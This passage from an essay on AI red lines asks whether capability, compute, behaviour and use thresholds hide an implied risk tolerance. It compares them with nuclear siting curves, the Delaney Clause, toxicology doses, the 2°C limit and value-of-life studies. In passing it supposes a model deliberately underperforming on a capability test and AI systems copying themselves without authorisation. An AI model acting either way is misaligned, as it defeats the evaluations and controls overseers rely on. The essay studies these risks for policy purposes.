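All this evidence is about how capability changes over time, whereas the implied-tolerance argument is about how risk changes with capability. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on the invented treaty's test. They would then cross the 20-point margin between the line at 60 and the danger at 80 in two years. If instead the first 10 points took a year and every further 10 took half as long as the previous 10, models would cross the margin in 18 months and gain the next 20 points in less than five months. The risk at each score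 could still follow a smooth curve.

Faster progress would probably make that curve worse, though. Cunningham and colleagues expect a sudden rise in capability to leave less time for safeguards, so a model that scores 70 could be more dangerous if it arrived in March than three years later. This is a good reason to limit self-improvement even if risk never jumps. It also means that a line at full autonomy may come too late. Human researchers were still in charge at Anthropic when progress doubled, so a ban on fully autonomous AI research would have permitted all of that acceleration. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report on similar grounds, saying that its argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage.

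### A jump at 70

Suppose the risk does jump at some score. In another invented example, a model adds a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of catastrophe if its true score is 70 or less, and a 5% yearly risk if it is higher. The treaty's line is still at 60. With a perfect test, the governments would be accepting a 1-in-a-million yearly risk from each model at the line, and hardly anyone would object.

But the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that measures 59 has a true score above 70 only if the test is wrong by more than 11 points, or 2.2 standard deviations. If all true scores were equally likely beforehand, the chance of this is 1.4%. Multiplying that by 5% gives a yearly risk of about 7 in 10,000, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the model is already past the jump. This is close to the 1 in 1,000 from the smooth-risk example, even though the two risk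 curves have very different shapes.

Now suppose the governments move the line to 45. A model that measures 44 would have to be 26 points, or 5.2 standard deviations, better than its result to reach 70. The chance of that is about 1 in 10 million, and the added risk is around 5 in a billion. On the smooth curve, the same move would only cut the risk to a little under a fifth of what it was.

| Line | Measured score | Yearly risk per million, if the test's standard deviation is 5 | Yearly risk per million, if it is 10 |
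|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 59 | 700 | 6,800 |
| 55 | 54 | 35 | 2,700 |
| 50 | 49 | 1.7 | 890 |
| 45 | 44 | 1.0 | 230 |

With the better test and a line at 45, the hidden risk tolerance barely matters, because the governments could agree with an observer who said they tolerate a risk of 1 in a million. It matters a great deal with a line at 60, because governments that thought they were accepting a risk of 1 in a million would be accepting 700 times as much. Which situation they are in depends on the safety margin, and how wide that margin has to be depends on the test.

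The margin also has to cover uncertainty about where the jump is. Suppose experts' best guess is 70, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Combined with a test error of 5, this gives a total standard deviation of about 11.2. A model that measures 44 then has a 1% chance of being past the jump, and its yearly risk is about 5 in 10,000. Testing weaker models would not reduce the uncertainty much. If risk is flat below the jump, we would expect a hundred models that score 60 to be harmless whether the jump is at 70 or at 61.

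Real errors also don't follow a bell curve out to five standard deviations. A company might discover a new way of instructing its model that adds 30 points, or the model might deliberately do badly on the test. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure that hid a true score above 70, the model that measures 44 would carry an added risk of 50 in a million, fifty times the baseline. The governments could still choose 45, but they would need some estimate of how often tests fail this badly.

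Anthropic has had a milder version of this measurement problem. One of its thresholds is an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress, and METR's estimate is a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval that includes values above and below 2. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic wrote in a filing before its share sale that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Both can be true if the threshold has a safety margin. A company that crosses an early-warning threshold by mistake loses some of its warning time, which is much better than discovering the mistake at the point of danger.

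A treaty that leaves a wide margin by setting its line at 45 forbids every model between 45 and 70, all of which are harmless in this example if the test is right. A government that wants those models for medical research will press for a higher line, but to argue for one it has to say how likely it thinks the test is to be wrong. So when risk jumps at a threshold, the argument about acceptable risk becomes an argument about how wide the margin should be.

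### Tolerating a risk, accepting it and choosing an option

Suppose the governments keep the line at 60, and everyone agrees that a model just below it carries a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The governments might say they permit this risk without accepting it.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of safety at work, distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting it. *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which it first published in 1988, explains that people tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it properly. They don't regard the risk as negligible, so they keep it under review and try to reduce it further. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it alone. The nuclear inspectors' two targets follow this distinction, since an operator whose plant falls between them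 has to keep looking for reasonable improvements.

Whether the governments accept the risk at 59 or merely tolerate it depends on what they do next. They would be tolerating it if, for example, they reviewed the line every year, required companies to make lawful models safer where they reasonably can, and lowered the line once weaker models could do the same useful work. If they do none of this and never look at those models again, they are accepting the risk, even if they say they only tolerate it.

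The distinction between tolerating and accepting a risk shows that the last premise of the implied-tolerance argument is too strong. A government that permits a known risk it could have forbidden tolerates that risk, but does not necessarily accept it. This doesn't defeat the argument, because regulators put numbers on tolerable risk too, and an observer can still ask how much risk the government tolerates and why.

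Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues raised a deeper objection in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They argued that, strictly speaking, people accept options rather than risks, and each option comes with a risk, along with costs and benefits. Suppose the governments must choose between no treaty, with a yearly risk of 1 in 100 from each new model, and a line at 60, with a risk of 1 in 1,000. They would prefer a line at 40, but their rivals refuse to sign it, so they choose 60. Saying that they find 1 in 1,000 acceptable would be misleading, since they would have taken 1 in 10,000 if they could, and would probably have signed at 1 in 500 if that had been the best offer. The line reflects the available options as much as the governments' attitude to risk.

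This objection applies just as much to written risk tolerances. If nobody can judge a risk apart from the option it belongs to, no single figure can be right for every model. A regulator with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 would have to ban a model that added a risk of 2 in 10,000, even if the model removed a larger risk by detecting epidemics early. The regulator could reasonably weigh the benefits before choosing a limit, but someone drafting a red line can do the same. On Fischhoff's view, the limit and the red line are both shortcuts for comparing options, and people should revisit them when the options change.

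The remaining premise is that a rule permits whatever it does not forbid. This is true of a single rule, but other laws often forbid what that rule permits. In England, a driver whose blood alcohol is below the legal limit can still commit the offence of driving while unfit through drink, so the limit alone does not show how much drunk driving Parliament tolerates.

AI red lines could work in the same way. Besides a threshold, the RSI statement calls for clear liability, an authority that can make developers demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems, independent auditors, and prompt reporting of serious incidents. A model below the threshold would still have to satisfy all of these rules. In the smooth-risk example, the most dangerous lawful model had no working safeguards and carried a yearly risk of 1 in 100. If another law required ordinary safeguards for all models, that risk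 would fall to 1 in 1,000 without any change to the line.

Some risk would remain even so, and a government that controls all of the rules is responsible for it. Treaty negotiators may control only the line. They can truthfully say that they left the models below it to national parliaments, and then the observer should put the question to the parliaments. But this excuse is rather weak if the negotiators know that most parliaments will do nothing.

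### Safe wells and safer wells

A line can also change what people believe about the things it permits. Millions of wells in Bangladesh contain natural arsenic, which causes cancer and other diseases. The national standard allows 50 micrograms per litre, five times the World Health Organization's guideline of 10. The danger rises with the dose and does not jump at 50. A well that measures 45 therefore counts as "safe" even though it has nearly as much arsenic as an "unsafe" well at 55.

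Lori Bennear and colleagues tested whether families would do better with a fuller explanation. In *Impact of a Randomized Controlled Trial in Arsenic Risk Communication on Household Water-Source Choices in Bangladesh* (2013), they randomly assigned villages to one of two messages. In both groups, they told every household how much arsenic its well contained and whether this was above or below the standard. In some villages, they encouraged people to use wells below the standard. In the others, they also explained that less arsenic is always safer, and encouraged people to find wells with lower levels regardless of the standard.

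The fuller message could have encouraged or discouraged switching wells. A family whose well measured 45 had a new reason to look for cleaner water, but a family whose well measured 55 might have decided that a well at 45 was not worth walking to. Slightly fewer households switched after the fuller message, though the difference was not statistically significant. The estimates were precise enough for Bennear and colleagues to rule out a large improvement. They concluded that a single spoken message of this kind, though cheap, was unlikely to reduce exposure more than the existing safe/unsafe approach.

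The trial gives defenders of red lines some support. People who had heard only about a line behaved about as well as people who had also heard that risk comes in degrees, so simplifying the message did no obvious harm. But the trial doesn't show that hiding the number is harmless, because both groups knew their arsenic level. It also tested one conversation with each household, while an AI company has analysts who can read a risk model and lawyers who can find the most dangerous thing a treaty allows.

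The wells also illustrate Fischhoff's point. A family can keep drinking water at 55 without accepting the risk of cancer, because the nearest better well may be far away or belong to someone who doesn't want visitors. We can't tell what risk the family would tolerate without knowing what alternatives it had.

### Lines on compute and capability

With a limit on training compute, there is certainly risk just below the line. Even if risk jumps at some level of capability, compute predicts capability too imprecisely for the limit to be set just below that level.

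The risk below a fixed limit also grows as training methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. On their figures, a developer could gain about 7 points a year on the Epoch index without extra compute. In a little over two years, the most capable lawful model would improve by 16 points, the difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 and its Claude Opus 4.8. Other estimates of algorithmic progress are several times faster or slower, so the rate of improvement is hard to predict, but capability would still rise under the limit.

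So the implied-tolerance argument applies to compute limits, and the tolerance rises every year that nobody lowers the limit. Governments that don't want to accept this could require states to declare and monitor runs between, say, 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. They would then be tolerating those runs in the Health and Safety Executive's sense, and would have some chance of noticing when a small run produced a dangerous model.

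The argument is strongest for capability lines, because the test measures something close to the danger. It applies in full unless there is good evidence that risk jumps at the line. Drafters can make the hidden risk tolerance unimportant by setting a margin that is wide relative to the test's errors and the uncertainty about where the danger starts. They can also reduce it with further rules for models below the line. If they do neither, they should give the public an estimate or admit that they don't have one.

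A red line on self-improvement also has risk just below it if regulators define it by pace. If the line is double the old rate of progress, a company at 1.9 times is doing much the same thing as one at 2.1 times. Full autonomy looks more like a difference in kind, but humans could rubber-stamp an AI system's research as easily as its launch decisions.

### Lines on behaviour

A ban on unauthorised copying doesn't permit some smaller amount of it just below the line. But a regulator who wants to prevent copying still has to choose an acceptable chance of it, so the standard of proof for developers contains a number that the red line leaves out.

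Advocates of behavioural lines ask for strong proof. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, members of a Forum council, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, suggest that a developer might have to present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The Beijing statement mentions quantitative guarantees as another form of proof.

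Suppose a regulator asks for 95% confidence that an AI system copies itself in fewer than one in a million tasks. The developer would need about 3 million realistic test tasks without a breach. If customers give the system 10 million tasks a day, a system that only just meets this standard could still copy itself ten times a day. To bring this down to one breach a year, the regulator would have to ask for a rate of about 1 in 3.7 billion, and the developer would need about 11 billion tests without a breach.

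The regulator would enforce the same absolute prohibition in both cases. Suppose that one unauthorised copy in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe. At ten breaches a day, the yearly chance of catastrophe is about 31%. At one breach a year, it is 1 in 10,000. Someone who reads only the words "no AI system may copy itself" cannot tell which of these risks the regulator has settled for. They would have to read the testing rules and also estimate how dangerous a copy is, which the rules don't include.

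Even mathematical proof leaves some risk to judge. The World Economic Forum article calls formal proof the gold standard for software, and a valid proof that a program never copies itself leaves no failure rate to estimate. But the proof applies only to the program as it is described, running on hardware that works as assumed. Someone still has to judge how likely it is that the description is wrong. The article also recommends built-in safeguards in case the safety case breaks down, which is sensible because safety cases sometimes do.

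Critics are right that red lines on AI behaviour involve a numerical risk tolerance, but they are wrong to look for it in the rule itself, which defenders can keep absolute. A system that copies itself once has broken the rule, and its developer can't argue that once in a billion tasks was within the allowance.

### Lines on use

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the clearest example of a line without a risk level. Its first article bans states from ever developing or keeping biological agents of types or in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The quantity matters only as evidence of purpose, so signatories did not have to decide how probable an epidemic would have to be before the ban applied.

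Work that the convention permits can be very dangerous. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox, apparently after the virus escaped from a university laboratory in her building. The convention allowed the research because it was peaceful. But the convention's drafters dealt with weapons and left laboratory safety to other rules, so it would be odd to infer that they had accepted the risk of such escapes. Those other rules are the place to look for how much risk of an escape Britain tolerates.

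The drafters did leave another risk, that states would cheat. The convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. A government that signs a ban without inspections takes the risk that it will be breached. But the implied-tolerance argument is about the risk that remains when everyone obeys the rule.

Some AI lines are similar. A ban on letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons specifies who must decide, and there is no neighbouring score from which to infer an accepted probability of harm. A ban on mass domestic surveillance is even less like a risk tolerance, because its supporters mostly object to the surveillance itself and would do so even if it worked perfectly and caused no accidents.

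Red lines on use protect less against dangers from widely available models, since a terrorist will ignore a rule about purposes. The World Economic Forum publication notes that governments would normally enforce such rules by punishing violations afterwards, which is little help after an epidemic. To prevent the misuse, governments must also restrict the model, which again requires them to choose a level of capability.

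IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets two kinds of limit in its sentence on weapons. No AI system should violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions, which is a rule about purposes. Nor should any system "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, which leaves somebody to decide how much help is too much.

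## What other fields found behind their lines

If every red line is an unstated risk tolerance, old rules that seem absolute should turn out to have a probability behind them. Regulators in several fields have put figures on reactor accidents they used to call incredible, residues they used to call zero and doses they thought had no effect. But these figures show that the rules were risk tolerances all along only if they were implicit in the rules from the start. Someone may instead have added them later because the rules had stopped working.

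### Incredible accidents

Until the late 1960s, reactor designers planned for the "maximum credible accident", the worst one they thought could really happen. They showed that the reactor's safeguards would protect the public in that accident and set aside anything worse as incredible. They did not attach a probability to the boundary between credible and incredible accidents.

F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority attacked this practice in "Siting Criteria—A New Approach", a paper for a 1967 conference in Vienna. He saw no logical way to separate credible accidents from incredible ones. An "incredible" accident is often a combination of ordinary faults, and a "credible" one may be extremely unlikely. Suppose a stuck valve, a failed backup pump and a misread gauge each have a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance of all three is 1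 in a million, which sounds incredible. But a reactor with 1,000 such combinations would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000. A stuck valve and misleading instruments contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

Farmer wanted engineers to consider the whole range of accidents. He plotted the size of a release of radioactive iodine against its yearly frequency and proposed a curve above which no accident should lie. Along most of the curve, a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. A regulator who cared only about the average amount released would have required it to be ten times as rare, so the curve gave extra weight to preventing large accidents.

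Farmer replaced the line between credible and incredible accidents with a tolerance, rather than uncovering one that the older rule already contained. He argued that some accidents classed as credible were less likely than some classed as incredible. If he was right, no single probability could have separated the two groups.

Once the curve existed, others could calculate what it allowed. Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, assumed that a reactor complied with Farmer's limit, calculated the highest risk to any member of the public, and suggested that it would be negligible. Okrent (1975), an engineer at the University of California, explained in a letter how to calculate a total by multiplying each size of accidental release by its frequency and adding the results.

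Okrent's sum shows that the total release a curve allows depends on whether it limits each accident separately or all accidents of a similar size together. If a curve of Farmer's shape allows a release of 1,000 units once in 1,000 years, it allows 10,000 units about once in 32,000 years and 100,000 units once in a million years. A reactor with one possible accident of each size, all exactly on the curve, would release an average of 1.4 units a year. A reactor with ten of each would release 14, although each accident would comply. Whoever applies the curve has to decide which limit it sets, much as aviation regulators had to decide how many kinds of failure would share their allowance.

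Beninson and Lindell write in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* that boundary curves of this kind can mark certain foreseen risks as unacceptable. The chart leaves out accidents that nobody has foreseen, so a reactor whose known accidents all lie below the curve still carries some further risk that Farmer's method can't count.

### "No residue"

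In 1958, the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which barred food additives that cause cancer. Congress later extended the ban to drugs for farm animals, but added an exception called the DES proviso, after diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that farmers gave to cattle. The proviso let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a cancer-causing drug if a test of the agency's choosing found "no residue" in the meat.

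Whether meat counted as free of residue depended on the instrument. If chemists can detect one part per billion of a drug, meat containing half that amount passes. If a new instrument can detect one part per trillion, the same meat fails, though it is no more dangerous. Residues of two drugs, each present at the same limit of detection, could also carry very different risks, because one drug may be a much more potent cause of cancer.

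In 1973 the FDA proposed to calculate how much of a drug added a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million and treat any smaller amount as no residue, instead of relying on the limits of detection. Sadowitz and Graham (1995), in *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks*, call this the first recorded use of risk assessment for a carcinogen in the United States. They report that the FDA relaxed the figure to 1 in a million in 1977, when it adopted a more protective model of how cancer risk falls with dose.

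The two changes had opposite effects on how much residue was allowed. Suppose a dose gives cancer to one test animal in ten. Under a formula that the statisticians Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan proposed in 1961, in which risk falls quickly at low doses, regulators would divide that dose by about 21,000 to bring the risk down to 1 in 100 million. If risk falls only in proportion to the dose, they would divide it by 100,000 to reach 1 in a million. The second rule allows a hundred times the stated risk but only about a fifth of the residue. Anyone who compared only the two risk figures would conclude that the rule had become laxer.

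Under current federal regulations (eCFR), the FDA still assumes that a residue poses no significant increase in risk to people if it corresponds to a maximum lifetime risk of 1 in a million in the test animals. According to a 1995 Justice Department opinion, FDA officials first determine the highest concentration that meets this standard, then consider the different foods through which a person might be exposed. The FDA acknowledged in 2002 that an approved test may therefore detect a residue that legally counts as "no residue".

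Congress had not written 1 in a million, or any other figure, into the proviso. The detection rule left some risk just below the line, but the size of that risk depended on chemists' equipment, and nothing suggests that legislators chose it. Cooper's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* describes an agency that grew steadily more familiar with quantitative risk assessment and more confident that it could use the method to reach acceptable decisions. The tolerance seems to have come from officials who had a new tool and needed a workable meaning for "none".

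### Doses with no observed effect

Toxicologists also use a line that sounds like zero harm, the "no observed adverse effect level" (NOAEL). This is the highest dose in an experiment at which researchers see no significant harm, and toxicologists usually apply their safety factor to it.

Researchers are less likely to detect harm when they use fewer animals. If none of 50 untreated animals falls ill and four of 50 treated animals do, the increase is not significant on a standard one-sided statistical test, so a dose that made 8% of animals ill could pass as having no effect. With ten animals in each group, a dose that made three of the treated animals ill (30%) could pass. Researchers also use biological judgement, and might worry about a rare tumour in a single animal. But if they rely on the statistics alone, a smaller experiment will tend to produce a higher "safe" dose.

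The statistician Kenny Crump proposed an alternative in 1984, called the benchmark-dose method. Toxicologists choose a small increase in illness, such as 5% or 10%, fit a curve to the results at every dose, and find the dose that would produce that increase. To allow for error, they use the lower end of the confidence interval for that dose. A small experiment gives a wide interval and therefore a lower dose, so researchers no longer gain from using few animals.

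The method also allowed researchers to estimate the risk at the NOAEL in old experiments. The European Food Safety Authority's 2017 guidance on benchmark doses drew on several such studies. For effects that an animal either has or doesn't have, the upper bound on the extra risk at the NOAEL was typically close to 10%. This is an upper bound for animals, before the safety factor is applied, so it doesn't mean one person in ten fell ill.

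Of all these cases, the NOAEL comes closest to what the implied-tolerance argument predicts. The risk was there from the start and researchers could recover it from the original data, but nobody had chosen it, and it varied between experiments with the number of animals. Toxicologists who used a NOAEL had permitted a risk they didn't know about, and if asked in 1980, they might have objected to tolerating a 10% risk in test animals. After the reanalyses came out, they could no longer say they were unaware of the risk. Users of the benchmark-dose method have to choose the percentage before finding the dose, which is the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

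### The 2°C limit

In 1995 the German government's advisory council on global change proposed a tolerable range for the Earth's average temperature. It took the lowest and highest averages of recent geological history, about 10.4°C and 16.1°C, and extended the range by half a degree at each end. The upper limit, 16.6°C, was about 2°C above the pre-industrial average. This precautionary limit lies roughly where the evidence stops, since human societies have no experience of a warmer planet, and the council did not derive it from a probability of disaster.

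European environment ministers adopted 2°C as a limit on warming in 1996, and governments made it a worldwide goal at Cancún in 2010. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they promised to hold warming "well below" it. None of these texts sets a required probability of success. Scientists had to address this when they calculated how much carbon dioxide the limit allowed, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to a given amount. Malte Meinshausen and colleagues calculated in 2009 that emitting 1,000 billion tonnes between 2000 and 2050 would give a 25% chance of exceeding 2°C, and emitting 1,440 billion tonnes would give a 50% chance.

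The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the following figures in 2021:

| Chance of staying below 2°C | Carbon dioxide people could still emit from 2020 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1,700 |
| 50% | 1,350 |
| 67% | 1,150 |
| 83% | 900 |

People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, so raising the chance of staying within the limit from 50% to 83% cuts the remaining budget by about 11 years of emissions. Two governments can both support a 2°C limit and disagree by that much about what it requires. Analysts often use the 67% row, which leaves a one-in-three chance of failure. An aircraft regulator would not accept those odds, and readers can't infer them from the word "limit". The percentages mainly reflect uncertainty about how the climate responds to carbon dioxide and leave out some other sources of error.

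These probabilities were added after governments had agreed on the line, and the Paris Agreement still contains none. They also differ from the implied tolerance, because they measure the chance of crossing the line under a particular plan. In that respect they resemble the standard of proof for an AI system that must never copy itself. They do not measure the harm from 1.9°C of warming, which would respect the 2°C limit. Governments plainly cared about that harm, because at Paris they also promised to pursue efforts to stay below 1.5°C.

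### The ban that stayed absolute

The Delaney Clause had no exception for ordinary food additives like the one it had for animal drugs. *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) quotes the clause, under which no additive "shall be deemed safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. This applied regardless of the amount of the additive or any benefit it had.

The FDA tried to read a risk tolerance into the Delaney Clause. In the 1980s it applied its risk threshold of 1 in a million to colour additives, which were covered by a similar clause. Its scientists estimated a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 9 million from the dye Red No. 19 and 1 in 19 billion from Orange No. 17. Even if every American had used the orange dye for a lifetime, the chance of it causing even one cancer would have been about 1%. But a federal appeals court ruled against the FDA in 1987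 because, as Sadowitz and Graham summarise the decision, Congress had intended to require zero cancer risk from these dyes.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost a similar case over pesticides. It had approved benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin as food additives before there was evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it concluded that they did, but refused to withdraw its approval because it considered the risk negligible. According to the case summary in ELR's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the court held that this decision violated the clause. Anyone who had inferred from the agencies' tolerance of a 1 in a million risk that the clause allowed it would have been wrong about the law.

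The ban was absolute only within its boundaries. A pesticide counted as a food additive if its residue became concentrated when the crop was processed. For residues on raw crops, or in processed food where they did not become concentrated, the EPA could weigh cancer risk against the benefits to farmers and consumers. A residue could therefore be legal in a fresh tomato but illegal once concentrated in tomato paste. The clause also applied only to substances "found" to cause cancer. Researchers testing 50 animals per group would almost certainly miss a substance that gave cancer to 1% of them, although they use high doses partly to reduce this problem. The clause left these risks in place, but hardly because Congress had judged them acceptable.

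In 1994 Congress was considering several alternatives. One bill would have set a firm risk limit of 1 in a million, regardless of benefits. Another would have let the EPA administrator decide what risk was negligible, and would have permitted a higher risk if the food supply needed it. The Clinton administration proposed a standard without a number, "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

Congress chose wording close to the administration's in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and applied one standard, a reasonable certainty of no harm, to both raw and processed food. The figure of 1 in a million appears only in a House committee's report, as the committee's understanding of how the EPA already defined negligible risk. The act still uses multiples of this unstated figure. If an existing pesticide prevents a greater danger to consumers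 or a significant disruption of the food supply, the EPA may allow up to ten times the yearly cancer risk and twice the lifetime risk that the standard would otherwise permit.

Congress did not have to find a tolerance in the old clause to make this change. It decided that pesticides should no longer come under a zero-risk rule and wrote a new rule for them. The clause still covers other additives, and the FDA has applied it even where it sees no danger to people. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because large amounts had caused cancer in male rats, although it explained that the way this happens in rats does not occur in humans.

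### 132 decisions about cancer

Travis and colleagues looked for risk tolerances in 132 decisions that US federal agencies had made about cancer-causing substances, each preceded by a risk estimate. For each substance, they recorded up to three figures: the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the expected number of extra cancers. They then compared the substances the agencies had regulated with those left unregulated.

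When a substance threatened few people, the agencies always acted if the individual risk was above about 4 in 1,000 and never acted if it was below 1 in 10,000. For substances that reached nearly the whole country, these levels fell to about 3 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Above the upper level, agencies acted regardless of cost. Between the levels, they regulated a substance only if this would cost less than about $2 million per life saved. Travis and colleagues were surprised by how consistent the decisions were, and proposed that agencies openly adopt the pattern as guidelines.

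Officials sometimes explained their decisions in these terms. When the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, it said the risk to the most exposed individuals was relatively high and might have justified action by itself. But so few people were exposed that the EPA expected only a small fraction of one death a year, and it also considered cost.

The study has several weaknesses as evidence of a tolerance. Travis and colleagues drew their upper and lower lines after seeing the decisions, which partly explains the good fit. The $2 million cut-off is based on only 23 chemicals. The risk figures are deliberately high estimates. For saccharin, the data give 1,200 deaths a year, but the FDA said the true number lay anywhere between zero and 1,200. Nearly a third of the population estimates were calculated as if everyone was as exposed as the most exposed person.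 The figures measure each substance's risk before regulation, so they show when agencies acted, not how much risk remained afterwards.

The pattern also seems to have been fairly new. Before 1980, according to Travis and colleagues, regulators generally agreed that they could ignore a lifetime risk below 1 in a million, however many people it affected. Every decision in the study's region of ignored risks dates from after 1983. By then, the threshold for small populations had risen to 1 in 10,000. The main chart includes only six decisions from before 1980, so it mostly describes the Reagan administration. If these decisions reflected a risk tolerance, regulators had apparently raised it a hundredfold for small populations within a few years.

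### The price of a saved life

Other researchers have tried to infer prices like the $2 million figure on a larger scale. Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, gathered published economic analyses of 587 ways to save lives in the United States. They converted each result to the net cost of saving one year of life, using common definitions where they could.

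The results ranged from measures that saved more money than they cost to measures that cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury reduction and $2.8 million for toxin control. A society that valued safety consistently would not knowingly pay almost 150 times as much for a year of life in one field as in another.

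But a survey of what measures cost doesn't show which ones regulators chose to adopt. In follow-up work, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the country could save 60,000 more lives a year by spending the same money on cheaper measures. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling objected that 79 of the toxin controls in their data had never taken effect, so nobody was spending the money Tengs and Graham proposed to move. She also argued that they had taken most of their toxin controls from two long-defunct regulatory programmes and ignored many benefits of regulation. If an agency studies a measure that costs $10 billion per year of life saved and rejects it, that decision is evidence of a limit on what the agency will spend. Researchers who record only the measure's cost will miss that evidence and see a wider spread of costs.

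Even the cost of an adopted measure is a poor guide to what people were willing to pay. A hospital that buys an extra year of life for $19,000 might have paid $100,000. Finding the most that a government will pay requires comparing the most expensive measures it adopts with the cheapest ones it refuses, and Tengs and colleagues did not design their survey to do this.

In 1987 Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour, and forty states did so at once. In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (2004), the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone study these choices and estimate that the change raised average speeds by about 2.5 miles per hour and the death rate on these roads by about 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each extra death. At the average hourly wage, that time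 was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of about a third.

Drivers slow down on dangerous roads and in bad weather, so a simple comparison of speeds and deaths hides the harm that speed does. In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) find virtually no correlation between the two in the raw data. They therefore isolated the effect of the new limit by comparing the affected roads with other roads in the same states, and with roads in seven states that kept the old limit. Their data covered 1982 to 1993.

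The $1.54 million is an upper bound. A state that accepted this exchange must have valued a life at no more than the value of the time it gained, but it might have valued a life at much less. This inference assumes that legislators knew roughly what the higher limit would do, and Ashenfelter and Greenstone point to a widely circulated 1984 report on its effects. It also assumes that legislators acted as typical voters would wish, for which the evidence is weaker. No state reversed its decision, but a state might have kept the new limit because drivers had got used to it.

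The states' choice in 1987 was also narrow, because Congress allowed limits only up to 65 mph. Congress gave states full control in 1995, and by the end of 1997, 27 of them had a limit above 65 or no daytime limit. So the 1987 decision doesn't show how much faster the states would have let people drive, or how many more deaths they would have accepted.

Ashenfelter and Greenstone could study 21 of the 40 states separately. The value of the time saved per death ranged from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. The states may still have shared a common attitude to risk, because most of the extreme estimates were very imprecise and a statistical test could not reject the possibility that the underlying relation between time and deaths was the same in every state. The only three statistically significant results averaged $2.31 million, about twice the $1.14 million average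 for all 21. Publishing only those three would have given readers tidier but more misleading evidence.

### Regularity and scatter

Travis and colleagues found consistency, while Sadowitz and Graham, who surveyed much of the same territory eight years later, found no "coherent or uniform process". The second pair were looking at the lifetime cancer risks that various US rules treated as important:

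| Rule | Lifetime cancer risk | What the figure meant |
|---|---|---|
| Radon in homes | 1 in 100 | The EPA recommended action |
| Carcinogens at work | 1 in 1,000 | Regulators treated the risk as significant |
| Abandoned waste sites | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The EPA considered this range acceptable |
| California's Proposition 65 | 1 in 100,000 | The state saw no significant risk below this |
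| Drugs for farm animals | 1 in a million | The FDA counted this as no residue |

Differences like these are weaker evidence against a common tolerance than they look. Suppose regulators will pay exactly $2 million to save a life, whatever the danger. If *N* people face a lifetime risk *p* and removing that risk costs *C*, each life saved costs *C*/(*N* × *p*). The regulators will therefore act whenever *p* is above *C*/($2 million × *N*). In three invented cases, this gives:

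| Source of the risk | People exposed | Cost of removing it | Lowest risk worth removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factory | 10,000 | $10 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| A city's water | 1 million | $100 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| A food sold nationwide | 200 million | $400 million | 1 in a million |

The smallest risk that these regulators will remove varies 500-fold, even though they always place the same value on a life. Someone who saw only the last column would think them inconsistent. Widely varying risk levels are therefore evidence against a fixed limit on individual risk, but they are compatible with a fixed price per life saved. Widely varying prices would be better evidence that no common standard exists, provided they came from measures that governments had actually adopted or refused.

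Regularity can also be misleading. The 1 in a million figure spread from the FDA to several EPA programmes, but its meaning changed. The FDA used it to protect some 200 million people who ate meat. Some EPA offices applied it to one hypothetical person with the greatest possible exposure, so the risk to nearly everyone else was much lower. Officials may have liked the number because it was round and familiar, as treaty negotiators might like 60. Technology can also produce a pattern by accident. Two of the risks that the agencies in the 1987 study ignored came from industries that already used the best available controls and could have been shut down by stricter rules.

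Agencies that state different limits can also allow similar risks in practice. In 1993 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that its acceptable lifetime cancer risk, 1 in 1,000, was about ten times as high as the EPA's. But its inspectors required plants to do better than the limit where practicable, while the EPA set strict limits and granted exemptions. The commission thought the practical effect was largely the same, which would mean that the stated limits greatly exaggerated the difference in the risk the two agencies tolerated.

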